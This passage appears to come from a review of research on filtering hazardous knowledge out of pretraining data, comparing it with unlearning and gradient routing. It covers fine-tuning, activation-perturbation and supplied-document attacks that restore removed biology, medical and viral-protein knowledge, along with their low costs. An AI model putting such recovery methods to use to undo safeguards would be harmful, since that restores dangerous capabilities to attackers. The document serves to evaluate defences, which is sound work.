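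Circuit breaking, the unlearning method that did best in the comparison by Che and colleagues, initially does about as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to the unfiltered model and got lower scores than filtering on the 868 questions and slightly higher scores on the 1,076. The case for filtering over unlearning therefore depends on what happens when someone fine-tunes the models.

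### Why a three-point drop counts as 33%

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran its own paired experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started by building six classifiers:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text
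- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written description of harmful content
- the same model with a description that stressed a different aspect
- a comparison of two models, one of them specialised in harmful text, which flags whatever the specialist finds much easier to predict
- a very cheap classifier that looks at single words and pairs of words
- a search for names on a list of dangerous items

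The researchers had no labeled documents on which to compare the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless science questions from MMLU, and a version without refusal training answered questions from WMDP. They then scored all the classifiers except the name search with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the harmful documents and raises few false alarms. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

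Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier for the full scan and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The small classifier alone lowered the trained model's score on the harmful questions, but with Sonnet added, the model scored slightly higher than one trained without any filtering. Adding the list of names to the small classifier brought no consistent benefit.

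Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A chatbot's answer to an exam question is tidy and stays on one subject, whereas a real page may have one relevant paragraph among unrelated text. They also suggest that the boundary of harmful content is easier to learn from examples than to describe in a prompt. The result shows that a high score on synthetic documents is a poor reason to trust a filter, but it doesn't prove that the prompted classifier would fail as a filter on its own, because they never tested it that way.

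With the chosen filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, which sounds odd for a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The figure comes from counting only the part of the score above the 25% that random guessing would earn:

share kept = (filtered accuracy − 25) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − 25) = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's margin over chance was one third smaller than the unfiltered model's. Measuring the reduction relative to chance is sensible because a filter can't be expected to push a model below guessing, but it makes a small change in accuracy look large when the starting margin is small. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

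The bigger weakness is that the unfiltered model seems to have known little to begin with. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model's score of 33.7% means it knew about 12 answers in 100, and the filtered model's 30.8% means about 8. By the same calculation, the GPT-4 of 2024 knew 76 in 100 on the biology part. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on that part, and Anthropic's unfiltered model may have done worse than that.

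The experiment therefore shows that filtering can reduce a score in a model that had little of the knowledge to begin with, but it can't show that a capable model would lose a third of its knowledge, let alone become useless to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence on both points. By the same formula, their filters removed 42% to 50% of the margin on the 868 questions and at least 84% on the 1,076.

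Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose or harmless chemistry and biology at the filtering threshold they chose, though the mathematics results were noisy. When they filtered more aggressively, scores on harmless chemistry and biology fell most, so a developer has to decide how much of that knowledge to give up in order to remove more hazardous text.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

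Filters like these must keep or discard a whole document. If a long article about a war has two sentences on a disease, discarding the article loses the harmless text, and keeping it leaves those two sentences in the training data. Models can learn from such short fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from English web pages that quoted a few French phrases.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, tests removing single tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Their models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show meaningful dangerous abilities. Rathi and Radford therefore tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

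Nobody can label billions of words by hand, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to label a sample of text. A sparse autoencoder splits a language model's activations into many components, some of which respond to a recognisable topic. They marked the tokens that strongly activated several medical components, along with neighbouring tokens in the same phrase. They then trained a classifier to predict those labels and ran it on the full corpus, which took much less compute than running the autoencoder.

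There are two ways to filter tokens labelled as medical. With loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each token. Both worked better than discarding whole documents. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could make a model as bad at predicting medical text as document filtering did, with less damage to its predictions on biology.

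Their main measure is the "compute slowdown". It relies on the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts a text, and they calculate it like this:

1. Train unfiltered models of different sizes and record how much computing each one took and its loss on medical text.
2. Draw a curve through these results.
3. Take a filtered model's loss on medical text and read off the curve how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict that text equally well.
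4. Divide the computing that went into the filtered model by that amount.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, and discarding documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. A model trained on unfiltered text could therefore have matched the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing.

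These slowdowns are easier to judge as model sizes. In this kind of training, the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the computation needed grows roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, a bit less than a fifth of its size. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, which would have hardly any medical knowledge.

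But 22 million is well below 61 million, the size of the smallest model in the series, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extrapolating the curve beyond the models tested. The true number could be quite different. The figure of 30 corresponds to a model size well within the tested range. An attacker starts from a finished model and can train it on medical text directly, so neither figure measures what it would take to restore the knowledge.

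The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. This is encouraging because, if the trend continued, filtering would work best on the large models that matter most.

Filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology, with a slight loss in biology for token filtering. The largest models then answered health questions in their own words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct, while document filtering had a milder effect. Some answers were coherent but false, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These are more convincing evidence of missing knowledge than the gibberish that RMU produced. However, the model that gave them has only 1.8 billion parameters and would have limited medical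 knowledge even without the filter.

Rathi and Radford tested the objection that a model has to know what is dangerous in order to refuse it. They trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal learned this better than the unfiltered model and refused health questions about twice as often. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Research on toxic language gives the objection some support, since models that saw less of it in training were sometimes harder to teach good behaviour.

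Their explanation is that a model can easily tell words it has practised from words it hasn't, even without medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost any document.

### What filters miss

Every filter makes mistakes. It may remove harmless text, which wastes data and may harm the model's useful abilities, or miss hazardous text, which the model can then learn from.

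The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the labelled proxy documents in a test set. Those documents were mostly scientific papers and versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The test set also included ordinary web pages, but the researchers took these from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so the test could not measure how many relevant web pages the blocklist misses. The corpus was in English, so the test provided no information about text in other languages.

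A filter that misses only 2% of relevant documents can still leave many in the training data. If about 11% of the 35 million documents that the strong filter removed contained proxy knowledge, the filter caught nearly four million relevant documents. At a 2% miss rate, it would have missed around 80,000, over three times the 24,453 papers in the forget set. This is a rough estimate, and many of those documents would mention the subject only in passing. The near-chance score on the 1,076 questions also suggests that a model of this size doesn't learn much from them.

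Rathi and Radford directly measured how classifier errors affect filtering. They randomly flipped some of the decisions of their best classifier, which already disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and then trained new models. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Further errors had a smaller effect, mainly because less of the benefit of filtering remained.

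A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove anything even slightly suspicious. This also removes a lot of harmless text, but a big enough model can learn ordinary subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that, with enough computing power, such aggressive filtering improved the trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping everything else. It also made the models worse in all areas, which would surely matter more to commercial developers than to researchers.

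Larger models usually need fewer examples to learn something, and Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable ones might acquire a dangerous ability from the few samples a filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. Filtering would then get more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. Their results show no such reversal, but their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion. The trend may well hold for a model a hundred times larger, but it should be tested before anyone relies on it.

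Good labels may also become harder to get. The models that labeled the data in these experiments were far more capable than the models being trained. A company training the world's most capable model has no better model to label its data.

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues name the narrow setting as the main limitation. They studied text-only models without chat training and measured one kind of knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They call for experiments on larger, more capable models.

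### Reports that filtering didn't work

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, gave a less favourable account in a public post. He wrote that the company had looked into filtering out information about chemical and biological weapons and decided not to rely on it. Removing only the most specific information had a fairly small effect on the models' abilities in these areas, and broader filtering had mixed results. He thought doing better would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected models to depend less on stored knowledge as they get better at research.

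Wei gave no numbers. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers reasonably replied that readers would need to know how good the filter was, what replaced the removed text, how much nearby knowledge the models lost, whether the tests were exam questions or realistic tasks, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Several of Wei's points are also predictions, which outsiders can't check against data.

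His account is still compatible with the published results. Chen and colleagues, at the same company, had reported a drop of 2.9 points, which can reasonably be called "fairly small". O'Brien and colleagues got a bigger effect, but they used a blocklist that removed a twelfth of all documents, and they worked with models that scientists would not choose for serious work. Filtering could lower a small model's test score to chance and still leave a large model able to help.

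The loss to scientists may be avoidable. Like Li and colleagues, Rathi and Radford suggest keeping a fully capable model for trusted users. They add that a company could train a copy of the filtered model on the missing content instead of training a new model from scratch. This would address Wei's concern about usefulness, but not his doubt about whether narrow filtering makes enough difference.

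O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what companies had disclosed by 2025 and listed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, among those that had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. None of these companies gave precise details of what they removed, how much of it there was or how they judged the result. The disclosures include no comparison of a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, so they don't show whether filtering worked at OpenAI.

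## Whether filtered knowledge returns under fine-tuning

Circuit breaking at first suppresses hazardous knowledge about as well as filtering does, so filtering is only worth the cost of a new pretraining run if it lasts longer than unlearning. There is good reason to expect that it will, because an unlearned model usually still has the knowledge, and a small amount of almost any training can bring it back. To restore the knowledge in a filtered model, which never had it, an attacker has to find the right texts and train the model on them. The amount of training needed varies widely between experiments.

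### Ten thousand steps on related papers

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on scientific papers about the proxy subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did the same to the unfiltered model and to two versions of it with circuit breaking, one of which also had latent adversarial training. They ran the attack four times and averaged the scores.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the circuit-breaking models' scores returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a minor amount of fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved, but after the whole attack they were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model on the WMDP biology questions. The researchers plot the scores as curves and describe the remaining gap in words. Before the attack, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was only eight to twelve percentage points, depending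 on the filter and the version of the test.

Their standard for success is lenient. They call a filtered model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered one after the attack, so a model that had regained nine tenths of the lost score would pass. They openly say they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little data.

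Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, made a stronger claim in a statement published by the University of Oxford, saying that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is hard to reconcile with the model's scores, which rose under further training. A filtered model can learn the removed subject like any other, but it starts with less knowledge of it.

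A second experiment gives better evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on encyclopedia articles that had nothing to do with biological weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. Training on unrelated articles can only restore knowledge that is already in the weights, and it restored none in the filtered models. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but it is unlikely to undo filtering that way.

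One attack did better against the filtered models than the researchers expected. It added a perturbation to the activations, without changing the weights, and tuned it so that the model answered 32 sample questions correctly. This raised scores on the ordinary multiple-choice questions but failed when the software scored each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation led the model to use general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which is plausible because 32 questions can't contain much virology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made this attack less effective but did little against fine-tuning.

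### Was the attack strong enough?

A safeguard can look durable because nobody has attacked it properly. In this case the attack had an unusual advantage, because the papers used for fine-tuning came from the same collection that the test questions are based on.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned on text that their filter had removed, using the 80,000 documents that their classifier rated as most relevant. With the same number of training tokens, about 150 million, these documents raised scores less than the papers did, especially when the software scored answers separately. The researchers add that the difference would probably shrink if an attacker had everything the filter removed, rather than just the top-scoring documents.

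The comparison may also explain why the gap didn't close. The unfiltered model was trained on a huge number of web pages that touched on these subjects, many only in passing, while the attackers had 24,453 papers. A few thousand training steps on excellent papers may not make up for missing the long exposure to mediocre web pages, at least in a model of this size.

Still, experiments like this can only show that particular attacks failed. O'Brien and colleagues say that other kinds of tampering would probably draw out more hazardous knowledge than the kinds they tried.

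Filtering also seems to withstand fine-tuning only when it targets knowledge. The researchers tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data, which fits the researchers' suspicion that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies.

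### Large against earlier safeguards, small for an attacker

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering resists more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards, which people could undo within several hundred steps and often within a few dozen. That is real progress. But compare the attack with the training that produced the model:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or about 0.06%

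The attacker used about 1/1,800 as much text as the developer, and so about 1/1,800 as much computing, because the computing needed to train a given model grows in proportion to the amount of text.

The attack is very cheap. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours, though it isn't obvious whether that covers one fine-tuning run or all four. Pretraining took about 15,600 chip-hours, and a run that used 0.055% of that would take just under nine. This is close to the 8.5 chip-hours per run that we get by dividing 34 by four, so the 17 hours almost certainly cover all four runs. At $5 per chip-hour, a single run would cost around $40 or $50.

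*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Aaron Maiwald and colleagues, makes a similar estimate and concludes that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. The price of the computing is right, but "reversing" is an overstatement, because the filtered models were still behind at the end of the attack. $50 buys only a partial recovery. Nobody has shown what a full one would cost, though doubling or tripling the budget would hardly deter anyone who could run the attack. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill for thousands more.

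They think the main obstacle for an attacker is getting the data. WMDP cost over $200,000 to build, and on that basis they suggest that a good fine-tuning dataset might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Hazardous material would be harder to assemble than the harmless proxy.

This argument is somewhat persuasive, because someone who can pick out the right papers already understands much of the subject and so needs the model less. The people a model would help most are the least able to choose the papers. The experiment with removed documents also supports the argument, since text chosen by a classifier worked less well than text chosen by experts. But the $200,000 also paid for writing thousands of exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. And O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort put into a dataset relates to how well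 it works.

Relying on scarce data has a further problem when the weights are public. One capable person can restore the knowledge and publish the resulting model, which everyone else can then download without repeating the work. Tamper resistance therefore helps only as long as nobody who can restore a model is willing to share it.

### The same test with medicine

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, also tests how well filtering withstands fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of their models on medical text and measured how much text it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU.

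In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens visible to the model, took 3 times as many, and undoing the complete removal of those tokens took 13 times as many. RMU was the easiest to undo even though its model began with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models. Its loss fell steeply as soon as fine-tuning began, while theirs fell gradually.

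The figure for document filtering is surprisingly low. It is barely better than RMU's, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best unlearning methods. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the test on models of up to about one billion parameters, and their filtered model matched the unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly 0.0005% of what it had seen in pretraining. The 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind after 305 million tokens.

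Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers defined recovery. Loss on medical papers depends partly on medical facts, but also on vocabulary, phrasing and the standard layout of a journal abstract. A model can learn the last three from very little text. The unfiltered models had trained on educational web pages and didn't specialise in medical papers, so a filtered model fine-tuned on such papers could match their loss without knowing as much medicine. Catching up on a test of specific facts is harder. Medicine is also a far broader subject than the biology in WMDP, and it overlaps with material that stayed in the training data.

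If that is right, the token counts from the medical experiments are useful for comparing safeguards but are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would restore usable knowledge. The results in *Deep Ignorance* are more relevant to that question, but they also come only from multiple-choice tests.

### Training against the knowledge

Filtering leaves it to chance what a model will make of a missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi suggest using the removed documents as well, as examples of what the model should fail to predict. Their method, DETER, works like this:

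1. A classifier ranks the training documents by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones until a fifth of the tokens are gone.
2. The model trains on the rest in the usual way.
3. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step on the most medical of the removed documents with the goal reversed, so that its predictions of that text get worse.

Reversed training of this kind, called gradient ascent, tends to damage a model's general abilities when developers apply it to a finished model. During pretraining, the model can recover because 50 normal steps follow each reversed one.

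Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. They applied RMU to the filtered model, so the RMU results reflect both methods combined.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering plus RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
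| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, restoring the filtered knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. DETER did little harm to other abilities. The largest DETER model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered model. It lost more on biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep, but not much more than the model with document filtering did.

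A model's low score before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning its safeguard will withstand. The largest RMU model initially did worse on medical questions than the largest DETER model, but it caught up with the unfiltered model after training on about a fourteenth as much text as the DETER model needed.

The factor of 20 shouldn't be taken too literally either. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain a model of this size, and a single high-end chip could train on them in less than a minute. Multiplying a very small amount of training by 20 still gives a small amount. The test for recovery is again the loss on medical papers, which has the weaknesses described above.

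When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to around 16 million tokens, or 0.08% of pretraining, DETER still did better than document filtering at the end on medical exam questions and similar tasks, but it no longer did better than token filtering. This comparison comes from one fine-tuning run per model. Reversed training seems to slow early relearning more than it limits what the model can eventually learn.

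With the number of reversed steps held fixed, starting them later in pretraining made the knowledge harder to restore. In larger models, though, an early start did less harm to other abilities and kept most of the resistance. In the 521-million-parameter model, suppression from the very beginning kept about 85% of the resistance of a late start. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a small or barely trained model hasn't yet separated medicine from other subjects, so suppressing medicine disturbs them too. If larger models separate subjects sooner, the method should suit them better. It would be good to test this next on a model of several billion parameters, preferably using factual recall to decide when the knowledge has been restored.

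### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Cloud and colleagues (2024) and Shilov and colleagues (2025) proposed another approach, called gradient routing. The developer reserves a small share of the model's parameters for hazardous material. Training on text labelled as hazardous changes only these parameters, and the developer deletes them before release.

One attraction is that a single training run produces both a complete model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else, whereas filtering produces only the reduced one.

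The other attraction of gradient routing is that it may reduce the harm from mislabelled text. If a filter misses a virology paper, the paper stays in the training data and the whole model can learn from it. Under gradient routing, the reserved parameters may already be handling virology when the model trains on the missed paper, in which case much of what it learns should end up in those parameters too. Rathi and Radford describe this as a benefit the method offers in principle. It would be valuable because filtering is so sensitive to labelling errors.

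How well the removal withstands fine-tuning depends on how completely the hazardous knowledge was confined to the reserved part of the model. If the rest of the model has learned none of it, deleting the reserved part should leave something close to a filtered model, and an attacker would have to teach it the subject from scratch. If some of the knowledge has leaked into the rest, fine-tuning could revive it, as it does after unlearning. The developer also has to guard the deleted parameters, since anyone who stole them could put them back without any training.

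According to Maiwald and colleagues, Roland and colleagues (2026) studied this family of methods in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtering hurts performance on the removed subject more as models grow. This extends the trend Rathi and Radford found past 1.8 billion parameters. But the finding concerns performance before an attack, which the RMU result shows can be a poor guide to performance afterward.

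### Models of DNA and proteins

Filtering is already the usual safeguard for specialised biology models, which learn from DNA or amino acid sequences instead of text. Their developers typically publish the weights. The models are small compared with chatbots, so modifying them takes little compute.

Filtering has held up poorly under fine-tuning in Evo 2, a genome model trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes. The BioRiskEval team, which built a set of tests for biological models, found that fine-tuning restored excluded knowledge within 50 steps, in under an hour on one chip. Black and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had left out, and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this second experiment is weakened because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. The same problem affects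 any recovery test on Evo 2, because a rising score shows that the model is learning but not that it has regained everything the filter removed.

Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own pairs of models. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models learn by predicting words. The team trained some versions on all available proteins and others on data without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins in other organisms.

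The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at filling in viral proteins and about as good on all others, and the effect of filtering grew with model size. The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein's function or stability, by comparing their rankings with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The filtered models' score rose by only 0.071, about a third as much. On non-viral proteins, both improved equally.

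Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences and recovered essentially all of the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, filling in viral proteins with the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The restored models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but that loss wouldn't deter many attackers, since it was less than a tenth of the performance regained on viral proteins.

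Recovery got more expensive as the models grew. At the same prices, the hardest group of viral proteins cost about $1 to restore in the 150-million-parameter model and about $14 in the 650-million-parameter model. Maiwald and colleagues suggest the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

That may be too hopeful. The total computing needed for recovery rose by a factor of between three and six from the second-largest model (650 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion), but the largest model also uses about four times as much computing per token. That difference could account for most of the increase, and the amount of data needed may hardly have changed. A larger model also takes more computing to pretrain, so the important measure is the attacker's computing as a share of the developer's. At 3 billion parameters, recovery took about 0.25% to 0.4%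 of the computing used in pretraining.

Maiwald and colleagues found that this share rises with model size, while Rathi and Radford found that it falls. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups trained their models. Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. If the data needed for recovery were the same at every size, the share would stay level for Maiwald and colleagues and fall for Rathi and Radford. The protein models did need more data as they grew from 150 million to 650 million parameters, so the difference in training doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

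### Why sequences may be easier to restore than text

Related sequences can give a model some of the information that a filter left out. All proteins are subject to the same physics, and some viral proteins have close relatives in other organisms, so training on a great many proteins makes any new one easier for a model to learn.

Maiwald and colleagues found signs that filtered knowledge can return even when the fine-tuning data excludes it. They fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only, and it got better at predicting mutations in viral ones. This closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed ahead. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not improve the filtered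 models' scores on biology exams. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the protein model was trained on the same task it was tested on, while the encyclopedia articles were unrelated to the exams.

Other results from the same study suggest that the head start is limited. When the researchers removed only some virus families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families, and knowledge of the remaining viruses didn't make up for the loss. Filtering also harmed predictions of how well a mutated viral protein works more than predictions of how stable it is. That makes sense if stability depends mostly on physics that all proteins share, while function depends on what a particular virus does.

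Access to data is probably the bigger difference. O'Brien and colleagues base their case for filtering on the expense of collecting expert-vetted hazardous text. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, as Maiwald and colleagues note, so an attacker has little to collect. They conclude that developers may need to restrict access to the models or to the data. Their finding that knowledge transfers poorly between virus families supports restricting data, because a model that never sees a family can't easily generalize to it from the others.

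The protein results also call for caution. The researchers trained one model per setting, and for less time than the original ESM-2 models, which probably made the effects of filtering look smaller. ESM-2 models also handle viral proteins rather poorly compared with other protein models. A model that regains its ability to predict viral proteins cannot necessarily design a dangerous virus, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects these scores to actual risk.

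The table compares the experiments. Their outcomes are not equivalent, because matching an unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers is much easier than matching its knowledge of specific facts.

| Study | Domain | Model size | Recovery budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Proxy knowledge in biology | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of pretraining | Scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model |
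| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times (documents) to 13 times (token removal) what RMU needed | Matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical text |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical text |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical text |
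| BioRiskEval | Viral genomes | Evo 2 | 50 steps, under an hour on one chip | Excluded knowledge returned; no unfiltered model for comparison |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | At most $79 of computing | Matched the unfiltered model almost completely |

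## Knowledge supplied by documents, tools or reasoning

A user who wants a filtered model's help with a subject it never learned can paste a document into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool. This is easier than fine-tuning, which takes some skill and equipment, and it doesn't change the model's weights. A sufficiently capable model might not need the document if it can work out the missing facts from the science that stayed in its training data.

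### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested how their models handle supplied text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. They asked for questions that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial after reading it. Their models took the test both closed-book, with the question alone, and open-book, with a passage containing the answer.

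The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to read, and the test required little beyond reading.

Circuit breaking hindered the models even when the prompt contained the answer. It disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces, including those from an abstract pasted into the prompt. Presumably a legitimate researcher who pasted in a virology paper would also get poor answers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining circuit breaking with filtering. The combination also helped when they put 16 solved questions in the prompt. Filtering alone protected less well than circuit breaking against that attack. But none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

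*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes tamper-resistant defence against supplied text as an unsolved problem. This problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose users can also switch off refusals and monitoring.

In the open-book test, someone had already found the right paper and made sure that the passage contained the answer. In a real project, the model might have to choose among hundreds of papers, notice that two of them disagree, and apply the results to a situation that neither describes. Background knowledge helps with all of this. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than non-experts, and they think the same may well be true of language models, but they knew of no direct test in large ones. Even with access to the same papers, a filtered model could therefore be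 much less useful than an unfiltered one.

Supplied data may also make filtering less effective in biology models. Some protein models look up related proteins when they make a prediction, so a filtered model could find viral sequences that way. Maiwald and colleagues mention this possibility in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, but they didn't test it.

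### Does someone with the documents still need the model?

O'Brien and colleagues responded to this problem in a 2025 footnote, arguing that if a search tool can find the harmful information, the model probably offers little uplift, because a person could use the same tool without the model. This argument holds only if people can find whatever the model can find, which is roughly true, and if the model adds little to the documents once someone has them, which is much more doubtful.

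Suppose the pupil wants to know the name of her grandmother's first cat. If the name is in a short letter in English, she can read it herself and doesn't need the homework tutor. If it is somewhere in 400 letters in faded German handwriting and she doesn't know German, she has the information but can't use it. A tutor that has never heard of the cat could still find the name in minutes.

Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, withdrew the argument in a public post in autumn 2026. He wrote that he had focused too much on the chatbots of summer 2025, which did not obviously help attackers who already had the data or a search tool. By the time of the post, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) were automating his experiments around the clock, and they helped him enormously even though he knew how to code. He also worried that the paper had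 presented filtering too favorably, since he considers it insufficient on its own for open-weight models.

O'Brien is right that the old argument fails for agents, since they do much of the work as well as finding information. But his experience is a weaker guide to what filtering achieves, because he was using Claude, which knows a great deal about programming. An agent that had never seen any code and had to work from manuals would probably have helped him less. It is useful to separate two quantities:

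remaining uplift = P(success with documents and filtered model) − P(success with documents alone)

benefit of filtering = P(success with documents and unfiltered model) − P(success with documents and filtered model)

The 2025 reply amounts to claiming that the remaining uplift is close to zero. O'Brien's experience is evidence about the total uplift from an unfiltered model.

Suppose someone has a 10% chance of repairing an antique clock with manuals alone and a 50% chance with manuals and a model that knows about clocks. If a model that never learned about clocks raises the chance from 10% to 40%, filtering removes only 10 of the 40 percentage points of uplift. If it raises the chance to only 15%, filtering removes 35 of them. O'Brien's experience fits both cases equally well. For hazardous tasks, the comparison that Casper and colleagues say is missing would distinguish between them.

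For a novice, the 2025 reply is mostly wrong. Scientists write papers for other scientists, and a novice who has the right paper may not understand it. A model can explain the terms, answer follow-up questions and suggest what to do next. The open-book test couldn't detect this kind of help. Its questions were supposed to be trivial for any non-expert who had read the abstract, so the reply holds for them by design.

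Still, filtering may be most effective against novices. A novice doesn't know which papers to look for, and a filtered model may not be able to identify them either. If the model relies on a bad paper or misreads a good one, the novice is unlikely to notice. This protection would shrink if someone who knows the subject shared a good collection of papers, since any novice could then give it to the model.

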